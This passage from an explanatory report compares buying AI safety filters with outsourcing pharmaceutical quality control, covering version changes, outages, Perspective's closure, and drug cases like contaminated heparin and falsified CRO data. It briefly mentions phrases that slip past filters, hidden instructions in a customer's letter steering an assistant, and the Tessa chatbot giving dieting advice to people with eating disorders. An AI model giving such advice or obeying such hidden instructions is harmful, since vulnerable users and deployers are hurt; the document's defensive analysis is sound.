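The second term matters because a company that sends 3,000 harmful messages to a filter in one afternoon may look like an attacker, and vendors such as Microsoft monitor how customers use their services. Without written permission to test, a careful deployer could lose its account. The seventh term matters to a company that buys Microsoft's classifier through UiPath, because a right to audit UiPath would not by itself give it access to any of Microsoft's records.

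The tenth term is a weaker version of EMA's ban. A vendor can still refuse to open its records, but refusing has consequences. A large customer may also be able to make the vendor pay for breaking the contract.

A small homework company will probably not get all ten. The first two should be the easiest to get, since the vendor only has to share figures it ought to have already and tolerate some unusual traffic. If the vendor refuses even those, the company can rely only on its own tests, and by EMA's standard it should not use the filter for a product aimed at children. For well-established software used as intended for less critical data, EMA allows that a certificate may be enough. By the same reasoning, a company that uses a filter only on its staff's internal office assistant could probably manage with a security certificate and its own tests.

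## Changes, outages and withdrawal of the service

Suppose the homework company tests its filter in March and approves it. In June the vendor retrains the classifier, so the version the company tested is no longer in use. A hosted filter can also go down for an hour or shut down permanently. Change control is the set of rules on which changes a supplier must announce, which ones the customer must approve, and what testing must come first.

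### Who approves a change

In its guidance on quality agreements, the FDA divides changes into those that the owner should review and approve beforehand and those that the contract facility may make without telling the owner. It lists the kinds of change the agreement should cover, including changes to ingredients and their suppliers, manufacturing processes, test procedures, major equipment and the numbering of batches, but leaves the two companies to decide which group each change belongs in. They should also agree on who validates a change before it goes ahead.

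A deployer and a filter vendor could sort their changes like this:

| Change | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| New classifier version | Deployer tests and approves it first |
| New definition of a harm category | Deployer approves it first |
| Different behavior when the filter fails | Deployer approves it first |
| Move to another hosting company | Deployer approves it first, because a new company will receive users' messages |
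| Urgent fix for a phrase that gets past the filter | Vendor makes it at once and tells the deployer within a day |
| Faster hardware that leaves every score the same | Vendor may make it alone |

Urgent fixes need their own rule because waiting is more dangerous for a filter than for a drug plant. A plant can stop production while the owner considers a change. But if a phrase that defeats the filter spreads through a school, a two-week wait for approval would leave pupils exposed.

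A right of approval can also block a needed change. In the FDA's fifth hypothetical case, a contract facility tells the owner about obvious powder segregation, meaning that the ingredients separate and one dose could contain more of the drug than the next. The facility adjusts its equipment, then concludes that only a redesigned process and different components will solve the problem. Its quality agreement forbids such changes without the owner's approval. The owner refuses, and the facility keeps making the drug by the flawed process.

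The FDA considers the facility in breach of CGMP, regardless of the agreement's terms on approval. It adds that owners may be reluctant to approve changes needed for compliance. It does not specify what the facility should have done, but the case of the broken equipment suggests that the facility should have stopped production.

The same thing could happen with a filter. Suppose the homework company refuses a new classifier because it flags more harmless questions, while the vendor knows that the old one misses a new slang word for a dangerous drug. By the FDA's reasoning, the vendor could not keep supplying the old version and blame the customer. The deployer should therefore have a right to test and delay updates, with a date after which the vendor stops running a version it knows to be defective.

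### Perspective: silent changes, then closure

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to check their models' output and remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

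Jigsaw retrained Perspective's classifier from time to time. It announced updates on a mailing list but warned users that it could not report every one and that scores might change without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

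A website that had kept its threshold at 0.5 would therefore have let through nearly half of what it used to block from such a collection. The new scores do not show whether Perspective had become better or worse. The drop could mean that the new version had stopped wrongly flagging thousands of harmless texts, or that it was missing real abuse. Only human judgments of the same texts could settle the question.

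Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity, although its answers had not changed. The toxicity score of another research system, published months before, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

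Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers, to measure online discussion in 50 and to clean training data in 29. The survey describes three problems with this dependence. Researchers drew conclusions the tool could not support, for example by treating its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech. They could not compare results from different years. They could measure the tool's biases but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who labeled the training data. One study in the survey found that an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

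Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw did not mention in its documentation. A deployer that sent it a 2,000-character message got a score for only the first quarter. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own their measuring tools, so they had reason to stress the drawbacks of relying on Perspective. But they point out that Jigsaw published more about its flaws than its competitors did, which makes Perspective look worse than services that nobody can inspect.

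In early January 2026 Jigsaw e-mailed its users that it was closing Perspective API. The e-mail, which qixils (2026) copied to a public GitHub page in *Add Perspective API*, gives "thousands of partners" about a year's notice and allows no new users after the first month. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the last day at 31 December 2026 and rules out direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

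A year's notice is generous, but a replacement will not give the same scores as Perspective. A website that blocked comments scoring above 0.8 has to find a new threshold on the new classifier's scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so developers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective after it closes. A website that wants scores for its own past comments has to collect them before the end of December.

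### When the filter stops responding

Microsoft's service still sends out answers unchecked when its filter fails, as it did in 2024. An error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered" is the only sign that this has happened.

Google's Model Armor, a filter for prompts and answers, also fails open on Google's own platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and carries on if the filter is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that this can expose unscreened text. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* concludes that an answer without a block signal does not prove that the filter ran, so a deployer should record skipped checks separately from clean results.

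Whether a filter's failure blocks a request can depend on how the deployer connects to the filter. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI services, blocks requests by default when the same Google filter returns an error, and a deployer has to change a setting to let the requests through. Google's filter skips files over 4 megabytes, while LiteLLM blocks them by default. A deployer that switches to or from LiteLLM could change what happens in an outage without changing the filter.

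Whether a filter should fail open (let messages through unchecked) or fail closed (block them) depends on the product. Suppose a filter that normally catches 90% of harmful messages goes down for an hour in two products, a homework helper for children and an assistant that drafts letters for an insurance company's staff. These figures are invented.

| During one hour | Homework helper | Office assistant |
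|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful messages | 20 | 1 |
| Extra harmful messages let through if it fails open | 18 | about 1 |
| People without the service if it fails closed | 4,000 pupils | 2,000 employees |

For the homework helper, failing closed is the better choice. The model itself would refuse to answer some of the 18 messages, but one answer about mixing cleaners could injure a child. The 4,000 pupils would lose the helper for an hour, during which they could ask a parent or open a textbook.

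The office assistant can reasonably fail open. If 2,000 employees each lose 15 minutes of work at $40 an hour, failing closed costs $20,000 and prevents roughly one unpleasant text from reaching an adult. This reasoning no longer holds if the assistant can also send e-mails or make payments, because its filter may then be the only thing that stops a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's letter, and a single miss could be expensive. During an outage, the company could let the assistant keep drafting letters and suspend its other functions.

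A deployer can avoid the choice by running a small downloaded classifier as a backup. The backup will probably make more mistakes than the main filter, but the homework helper could use it for an hour with a stricter threshold.

Short delays can leave more messages unchecked than an outage. If the homework helper handles 100,000 messages a day and 0.1% of the checks time out, a filter that fails open leaves 100 messages a day unchecked. Over a year that is 36,500, nearly twice as many as in the one-hour outage, and nobody will notice them unless the company counts the error entries.

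### Many deployers, one vendor

When many companies use the same filter, an outage affects them all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a filter that is down for one hour in every 1,000. With separate vendors, about one company is without a filter at any given moment, whereas with a shared vendor, all 1,000 lose it for the same hour about every six weeks. The average downtime is the same, but the shared outage is harder to handle because companies that want to switch all approach the same alternative vendors, and people who want to misuse chatbots can try 1,000 unprotected products in the same hour.

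Blind spots spread in the same way, because a phrase that gets past a shared classifier gets past it in every product. Adding another filter helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two filters that each independently miss 10% of harmful messages would together miss 1%. If both use the same classifier, they still miss 10%. A deployer that bought UiPath's filter as a backup for Microsoft's would get Microsoft's classifier twice, and an outage would probably affect both.

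Perspective shows a less obvious form of shared failure. Developers used it to remove toxic text from training data and then to grade the models they had trained. Hartmann and colleagues explain that an error in the classifier could then affect a model and go undetected, because the same classifier graded the model. A deployer runs a similar risk if it gets both its filter and its test messages from one vendor.

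Sharing a vendor also has the advantage that one repair protects every product using the filter. If a poison center reports a misspelling that the filter misses, the vendor can update the filter for 1,000 products in a day, whereas separate filters would each need their own repair. A sensible deployer might therefore use a widely shared filter and keep an independent one for the few kinds of content that could lead to injury.

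### Tessa

Researchers built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and the company Cass operated it free of charge. Although Tessa was not a filter, its safety came from a restriction that Cass could remove. The original version could choose only from answers its designers had written in advance, because they considered AI unready for people with eating disorders.

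In 2022 Cass carried out what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now write its own answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organisation screenshots.

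Rauws said the vendor's upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, but Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both could be true, since a contract can allow upgrades in general terms without requiring the vendor to announce each one. If so, the contract had no working change control, and NEDA learned about the new feature from a member of the public.

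NEDA had earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating disorders charity to avoid "unhealthy" foods. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had led the design, denied that her team wrote it. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had already seen Tessa give an unscripted answer.

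Because a chatbot with a fixed script can give only the answers on its list, NEDA could have detected the upgrade by asking the same 50 questions each week and checking for any sentence that was not on the list. Without such a record, it is also hard to measure the harm. Gizmodo repeated Maxwell's point that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 or so users had received similar advice. NEDA had also decided to close its telephone helpline, so people who lost the chatbot could not rely on the helpline for long.

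### A vendor's change or a wrong setting

When a filter starts behaving differently, the deployer may not be able to tell who caused the change. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026), posted on Microsoft's support forum on 28 January 2026, an LG Electronics employee reported that Microsoft's filter now rated as low severity some messages it used to block as high-severity violence. The examples were Korean requests for the latest technology news and for news about Yemen. Lee said LG had not changed its settings, and asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier and how LG could see a history of changes.

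A Microsoft moderator replied on 4 February that the support team had supplied filter settings that blocked the messages, and that the customer had confirmed this solved the problem. The reply did not answer the question about the classifier.

Settings alone do not explain what Lee described, because the message's severity level had changed, and thresholds do not affect that level. A new classifier would explain the change, and so would a change in LG's software, if it had begun to send different text along with the question. The published thread does not contain enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

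Asking for news about Yemen is harmless, so the low rating was probably more accurate than the high one, and it is unclear whether anything had gone wrong. If the new settings block that question again, the support team will have reintroduced a false alarm.

LG could have separated the possible causes by running a second copy of the filter as a control, with its settings recorded and left unchanged, and sending it the same messages every day. If scores shift together in the control and the live product, the vendor has probably changed something. If they shift only in the live product, the cause is probably the deployer's own settings or software.

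A deployer can also use the wrong version without knowing it. In *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer showed that the question "Which artist could help with a murder?" passed the filter when the request did not name a version, because the service defaulted to an older classifier.

### Terms for changes and closure

A deployer needs a version of the filter that stays the same until the deployer chooses to switch. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a version dated September 2024, which a deployer can select to keep the filter's behavior consistent, although Hartmann and colleagues state that the service has only a "latest" version that may change at any time. Google has let customers choose numbered versions of Model Armor since May 2026, but a deployer that selects "Stable" instead gets upgrades automatically.

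A version number is useful only if the vendor does not change that version after releasing it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records that version 3, released on 25 May 2026, got an upgraded filter for hate speech, harassment and dangerous content on 20 July. Google Cloud also updated version 4 in November without changing its number. Each was the newest version at the time, so Google may stop changing a version once it becomes "Stable". The contract should require a new version number for any change to the scores.

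Vendors should give customers enough notice of a change to test it. In August 2026 Google announced that versions 1 and 2 would retire on 29 November, and it later moved the date to 17 December for most regions (Google Cloud, *Model Armor release notes*). That gives customers in those regions about four and a half months. Each notice should come with a change log entry. Runlayer, a small security vendor, lists every version in use in *ToolGuard Model Versions* because an update can change which traffic the filter blocks. Google's log gives dates and descriptions, such as fewer false positives, but no error rates. A useful entry would give the miss rate and false alarm rate before and after the change, for each category and language.

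Before switching, the deployer should run the old and new versions on a fixed set of messages that people have already judged, large enough to show the differences that matter. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks: a control set that researchers rescore each time they add a model. The deployer should compare individual messages as well as totals. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 harmful messages and the new one misses 80. The new version may have caught 70 of the old misses but let through 50 messages that the old version stopped. If those 50 are all about overdoses, the homework company should refuse the upgrade until the vendor has fixed them. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* advises customers to try the latest version on realistic traffic before they use it in production.

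The exit period has to be long enough for all of this work with a new vendor, from choosing a classifier to finding a threshold and running both filters together. Six months would be a reasonable minimum for a small company, and Perspective's users got a year. During that time the vendor should keep the old version running unchanged, continue to accept test messages, and let the deployer export its past scores. None of this helps if the vendor goes bankrupt and switches off its servers, so a company whose product cannot safely run without a filter should have a downloaded one tested and ready.

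## Where outsourced quality control has failed in medicines

Outsourced quality control still fails in the drug industry despite audits and government inspections. A laboratory can run a test honestly and miss a fault because the test cannot detect it. A contractor can take on more work than its staff and plant can handle, or report false results. A buyer needs a different defense against each of these failures, since an audit that exposes invented data won't improve a test that measures the wrong thing.

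### A test that could not detect the fault: heparin, 2008

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals give it to patients on dialysis or having heart surgery. Small Chinese workshops extracted crude heparin from pig intestines, consolidators mixed batches from many workshops, and larger plants refined the mixture into the active ingredient. Baxter, which supplied about half the US market, bought the ingredient from another US company, Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), and turned it into vials of medicine. SPL had a plant in Wisconsin and a joint venture with a Chinese partner in Changzhou.

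In January 2008 the FDA began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the sequence of events. Baxter recalled nine batches of heparin on 17 January. The FDA then had Baxter postpone a wider recall until the agency knew that the other large manufacturer could prevent a shortage, so Baxter did not recall its remaining vials until 29 February. On 17 March the FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap dietary supplement.

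The contaminant also prevents clotting. According to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), an FDA official put its cost at about $20 a kilogram, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. The FDA believes that someone added it to make money.

*Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains why the standard potency test missed the contamination. The test measured how well a sample prevented clotting, on the assumption that any contaminant would make the sample weaker. If a fifth of a batch were chalk, the batch would have 80% of the strength of pure heparin and would fail. If that fifth were instead a substitute with 80% of heparin's strength (an invented figure), the batch would have 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% of full strength and could pass.

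The rules required the makers of both the active ingredient and the finished drug to run the standard tests, but neither maker's tests detected the contaminant. A buyer that repeats its contractor's test can catch a careless or dishonest contractor, but it will miss any fault the test does not measure.

The FDA published new screening methods on 6 March. Since October 2009 the official US standard has required two more kinds of test. Nuclear magnetic resonance records how atoms in a sample respond to a strong magnetic field, which gives a pattern characteristic of the chemical structure, and chromatography separates a mixture into its components. These tests establish that a sample is heparin and contains none of the known contaminant, whereas the old test established only that it behaved like heparin. By June 2010 the FDA had collected 141 samples of imported heparin and found three contaminated,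 one of them after the crisis had ended.

A better test still depends on the laboratory that runs it. Brennan (2017) reported in *Chinese Heparin Contamination Questions Return With New FDA Warning Letter* that the FDA had sent a warning letter to a Chinese contract laboratory that tested heparin.

#### The inspection that never happened

The FDA had a chance to inspect the Changzhou plant in 2004, when Baxter applied to move its supply there from Wisconsin. An FDA employee requesting the inspection picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the correct reference numbers for Baxter's application and the SPL plant, but the system did not flag the mismatch. The FDA had inspected the other plant, which then made a simple diuretic and an antibiotic, two years earlier, so an official decided that no new inspection was necessary.

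The congressional staff accept that an inspection in 2004 could not have found a contaminant that entered the supply around 2007. They think an inspection might have exposed other weaknesses, including the plant's failure to register with the Chinese drug regulator, which meant the plant was probably not under Chinese supervision either.

Baxter's own records show that it knew the FDA had never inspected the plant. It began receiving the ingredient in 2004 but did not audit the plant until September 2007, relying until then on another company's earlier assessment, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin*. The FDA inspected the plant in February 2008. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) lists what the inspectors found:

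- The plant had no evidence that its process removed impurities, and no limits on how much impurity was acceptable.
- It had used crude heparin from a workshop that it had itself judged unacceptable, in batches it shipped to the United States.
- It had not checked that some of its test methods worked under its own conditions.
- Unidentified material was stuck to the inside of tanks labeled clean.

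The congressional staff thought these findings differed so much from Baxter's audit that either the auditors were incompetent or the plant had deteriorated sharply in five months. Baxter disagreed, saying in PharmTech's *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny* that its audit had found similar problems. If so, Baxter knew about the problems and kept buying while the plant worked on them. Either way, the audit did not stop any shipments. The FDA could not link the allergic reactions to the faults it found at the plant, although the workshop the plant had rejected shows how easily unchecked material could enter.

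The plant argued that industry guidance does not normally require a full list of impurities for ingredients from animal tissue, and that impurities in heparin are hard to isolate. The FDA replied that this difficulty did not excuse the plant from setting limits, and refused further shipments. Nobody has established who added the contaminant. Two Chinese consolidators denied the FDA full access, and other suppliers turned away Baxter's investigators.

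#### Counting the dead

The congressional staff attributed at least 81 deaths to the episode, and *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 for North America. The FDA could not link any particular death to contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 death reports it analyzed gave a batch number, and many of the patients were already very ill. The agency concluded that heparin had probably caused three of the deaths, but did not know whether those patients had received contaminated batches.

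The evidence that contaminated heparin hurt people is stronger than the evidence for any death toll. Government researchers compared 21 dialysis centers that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that the reactions were significantly associated with Baxter's heparin. GAO reports 176 adverse events for February 2008, compared with 13 a year earlier and 7 a year later.

In a purchased safety filter, the equivalent is a benchmark of explicit hate, which cannot reveal that a classifier misses the implicit kind.

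### A contractor beyond its capacity: Emergent, 2020 to 2022

Emergent BioSolutions, a US contract manufacturer, agreed in 2020 to make Covid-19 vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The US government had awarded Emergent a $628 million contract that May to reserve the plant's capacity. The two vaccine companies then signed manufacturing agreements worth $482 million and $174 million.

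Most public information about the case comes from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The staff had a political interest in criticizing a contract that the first Trump administration had awarded. But their evidence consists largely of the companies' own e-mails, audits and briefings, and several of the most damaging statements came from Emergent's executives.

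#### What the buyers knew

Almost everyone involved knew about the problems before production began. In April 2020 a government agency found "substantial evidence" that the plant did not comply with current good manufacturing practice, and FDA inspectors found untrained employees and poor separation between work areas. In June both vaccine companies audited the plant and found weak controls against contamination. The FDA told Emergent on 11 June that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial work. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that it was "a huge understatement" to say the company's quality systems had room to improve, but a month later he assured AstraZeneca that he was confident in them.

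Both buyers accepted Emergent's plans to correct the faults and went ahead before it had corrected them. On 24 July an AstraZeneca employee objected that production would start soon at a plant the FDA thought unprepared. AstraZeneca signed its detailed manufacturing agreement the same day. In October Johnson & Johnson's reviewers found mold, damaged floors and overcrowded equipment, and in November its executives decided to proceed, noting that the decision was "not without known risks".

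Emergent's staff could not keep up with the work. The company told the government that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience, and the plant's senior director of quality changed twice in under a year. AstraZeneca sent its own team in November 2020 after microbes ruined several batches. Its chief microbiologist saw one worker without a hair net and another sitting on the floor, and the team blamed the contamination partly on poor cleaning.

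#### The contaminated batch

Making two vaccines in one Emergent plant also created a risk of cross-contamination. On 5 March 2021 Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result on a batch of its vaccine, and further testing showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated the batch. A Johnson & Johnson representative blamed Emergent's staff for failing to decontaminate themselves and dispose of waste properly. Emergent did not inform AstraZeneca or the government until 26 March.

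Emergent had also made inspection harder. In early February, it refused repeated requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit the plant before the FDA did. According to a consultant working for Emergent, employees removed yellow tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers about an hour before the FDA's tour on 11 February, then put them back that evening. The consultant concluded they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

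The government stopped production in April 2021. The FDA allowed it to resume in late July despite five remaining concerns, and the new batches failed too. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) brings the losses up to date:

| Doses lost | Millions |
|---|---|
| Rejected or abandoned, late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 |
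| Expired while in quarantine | 60 |
| Rejected or abandoned after production resumed | 90 |
| Remaining doses from the restarted plant, rejected in 2022 | 135 |
| Total | 525 |

The FDA released about 180 million doses made before the shutdown, after tests showed they were safe. The government had paid $330 million by the time it canceled its contract in November 2021. Johnson & Johnson ended its contract in 2022, after learning about the removed tags from the House investigation. A Johnson & Johnson representative distinguished between being unable to make something and withholding information.

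The audits in this case found the faults, but the buyers decided that the pandemic justified the risk. With thousands of people dying every day, a delay would also have done serious harm. The buyers had not set a condition that would have halted production if Emergent missed its repair deadlines. Testing each batch gave better protection than Emergent's promises, because Johnson & Johnson could detect the contamination whatever Emergent told it.

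A filter vendor similarly exceeds its capacity when it signs up customers in ten new languages without hiring staff who can read those languages. It may also fall so far behind on reports of content its filter missed that known gaps go unfixed for months.

### Results that regulators could not trust: contract research, 2014 to 2025

Before a generic drug reaches the market, its maker normally has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the same amount of active substance in the body. In a typical study, volunteers take both versions and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over several hours. Generic companies often hire a contract research organization (CRO) to run these studies. Because approval rests largely on the study, a CRO that reports false results can undermine the approvals of many companies at once.

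| CRO | What inspectors found | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | Manipulated heart recordings in nine studies | EU suspended about 700 products in 2015 |
| Semler, Bangalore | Evidence of substituted blood samples | FDA required sponsors to repeat studies from 2016 |
| Synapse Labs, Pune | Irregular data and inadequate records | EU suspended or refused most of over 400 generics in 2024 |
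| Raptim Research, Navi Mumbai | Nearly identical results in different skin studies | FDA rejected all its laboratory skin data in 2025 |

#### GVK and the reach of a doubt

French inspectors examined nine studies at GVK's site in 2014 and found falsified electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in all of them. Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015) reports the French regulator's view that the recordings seemed to come from one person instead of several volunteers, and that at least ten employees were involved. The manipulation appeared to have lasted at least five years.

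GVK BIO objected that the heart recordings only tracked the volunteers' health and had no bearing on whether the drugs were equivalent. The French regulator agreed on that point. GVK BIO also complained that EMA had extended doubts about nine studies to every study done at the site.

EMA reasoned in *GVK Biosciences* (2015) that systematic manipulation by so many people over so long a period made the site's data generally unreliable. It did not claim to have shown that the blood measurements were false. EMA's argument seems the better one, because a sponsor has to supply evidence that a drug is equivalent, and evidence from people who routinely invent records is weak even where nobody has caught them doing so. However, the argument counted against the drugs even though EMA found no sign that any of them were harmful or ineffective.

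About 300 products (counting each strength and form separately) stayed on sale because data from elsewhere supported them. About 700 lacked such data, and EU countries had until 20 August 2015 to suspend them, according to Medical Xpress' *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015). Countries could keep a medicine available if patients had no adequate alternative, and its maker then had 12 months to supply new data.

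#### Semler and the checks that missed it

At Semler, FDA inspectors found a spreadsheet on the company's server that recorded sample substitutions. For one study, it paired volunteers 41 to 60 with 20 other volunteers. When the inspectors had Semler plot the drug levels in the volunteers' blood, each pair's curves were almost identical. Different people absorb and clear a drug at different rates, so 20 such matches are very hard to explain innocently.

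Semler argued that if anyone had switched samples, its routine reanalysis, in which the laboratory measures some samples a second time, would have failed. The FDA rejected this. A swapped sample gives the same result twice, so repeating the measurement checks the instrument but not whose blood is in the tube. Semler then hired outside consultants, who reported no direct evidence of switching but found the same suspicious patterns and could not explain them physiologically.

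Earlier inspections had also missed the problem. According to Redica Systems, which sells inspection data, the FDA visited the site in December 2013 and September 2014 and issued no list of objections either time. One investigator took part in both the 2014 visit and the 2015 visit that found the spreadsheet.

A sponsor with the raw measurements could have looked for duplicates itself. Sixty volunteers make 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 / 2), and a computer can compare every pair of curves in seconds. Close matches would not prove fraud, but the sponsor would know which samples to ask about.

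In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016), the FDA told sponsors with approved drugs to repeat their studies at another contract research organization (CRO). Meanwhile it changed the generics' rating to BX, meaning there was too little evidence to treat them as interchangeable with the original drugs. The generics could stay on the market, but they lost much of their commercial value because generics sell mainly as substitutes. Companies still awaiting approval had 30 days to send the FDA a plan for replacing the data.

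#### Synapse, Raptim and the sponsors' position

Similar cases have continued. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating* reports that the FDA downgraded at least 100 generic applications after rejecting all data from two more Indian CROs, in a case dating from 2021. Then Spain's medicines regulator prompted a European review of Synapse Labs. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that only around 35 of the more than 400 medicines under review had enough data from other sources. The rest lost their authorization or could not get one until their makers produced new evidence. EMA's *Synapse* (2024) largely confirmed this result. National authorities could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients depended on the drug. The FDA followed, and companies that had used Synapse had to repeat studies to regain their ratings.

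EMA's findings at Synapse were less specific than the findings at Semler. EMA found irregular data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems, which raised serious doubts but did not establish who had falsified what.

ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies*, a law firm alert, quotes the FDA's conclusion that Raptim "created and caused the submission of falsified" data. Some of Raptim's studies measured how a drug passes through donated skin, a common way to compare creams, and the FDA found nearly identical results from skin donors in different studies. In March 2025 it told sponsors whose approvals depended on such laboratory studies to repeat them at a different research organization. The inspections behind the decision ran from 2019 to 2023, so sponsors may have relied on unsound data for years before the FDA warned them.

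In all these cases the sponsors suffered the consequences whether or not they had known about the problems. This follows the rule, restated in FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, that sponsors are responsible for their own data. The threat of losing an approval gives them a strong reason to check a CRO's work, but in these cases they often did not check it well enough.

A filter vendor could falsify results by presenting its English error rates as its Polish ones, or by reporting tests it never ran. A deployer might notice the identical figures, but no regulator would make the deployer take its chatbot offline and retest the filter.

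### Outsourcing and distance

These cases do not show how often outsourced quality control fails. FDA slides list four CROs with rejected studies between 2021 and 2025, but whether that is alarming depends on how many CROs were inspected. Regulators choose some sites because they already suspect a problem, which raises the failure rate among inspected firms. They also miss some failures, as the clean inspections at Semler show.

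The cases also do not show that companies do better when they keep quality control in-house. In 2013, the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs from Ranbaxy's own plants and false statements to the FDA.

Most of the contractors in these cases were also far from their customers, which makes it hard to tell what caused the trouble. Suppose that 100 plants of each type have this many recalls in a year (invented figures):

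| | Nearby | Far away |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own plant | 2 | 5 |
| Contractor's plant | 2 | 5 |

In this example, contractors are no worse than the company itself, but distant plants have more recalls. A company that compared its own nearby plant, which had 2 recalls, with a distant contractor, which had 5, might blame outsourcing for a difference due entirely to distance.

Gray, Roth and Leiblein (2011) isolated the effect of distance in *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing* by comparing drug plants in Puerto Rico with matched plants that the same companies ran on the US mainland. They used FDA inspection records to estimate each plant's risk of breaking CGMP, and the risk was significantly higher in Puerto Rico. Outsourcing cannot explain the gap because each pair had the same owner, and a weaker regulator cannot explain it because the same FDA rules apply in both places. The researchers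 attribute it to know-how passing less easily between distant sites. Consistent with this, *Colocation Still Matters* (Gray, Siemsen and Vasudeva, 2015) found that drug plants that shared a site with research and development complied better with quality rules.

More recently, *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) matched generic drugs made in India with equivalent ones made in the United States. The Indian-made drugs had 54% more reports of severe adverse events. This study too compares places, and does not separate contractors from companies that own their factories. The two countries also differ in prices, wages, supervision and other ways besides distance.

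There is less evidence on outsourcing itself. *Global Sourcing and Quality Recalls* (Steven, Dong and Corsi, 2014) linked outsourcing to more product recalls, especially when the supplier was abroad. The study was not specific to medicines, and companies were not assigned to outsource at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the link.

Neither distance nor outsourcing alone explains both the Baltimore and Changzhou failures. Emergent, the Baltimore contractor, was in the same country as one of its customers, and staff from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson visited, yet it failed badly. SPL partly owned the Changzhou plant, so for SPL the plant was distant but not fully outsourced.

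Recall and inspection records also depend on how closely anyone checks for problems. *Baxter Heparin Manufacturing Process*, a slide deck citing a 1998 GAO report, puts the average time between FDA inspections at 2.7 years for US plants and more than 30 years for Chinese ones. On those schedules, inspectors would have about a 37% chance of visiting a US plant during a fault that lasts one year, and about a 3% chance of visiting a Chinese one. Official records would therefore understate the problems at distant plants.

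Companies also choose which work to send out, and this can make contractors look worse than they are. Suppose a company fails at 2% of its easy tests and would fail at 10% of its hard ones, so it sends the hard ones to a contractor, which fails at 6%. The contractor's recorded failure rate is three times the company's, even though hiring it cut failures on the hard tests by 40%. Similarly, when a five-person company buys a safety filter, the filter should be compared with the one those five people could have built.

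## Where outsourced safety work has failed in AI

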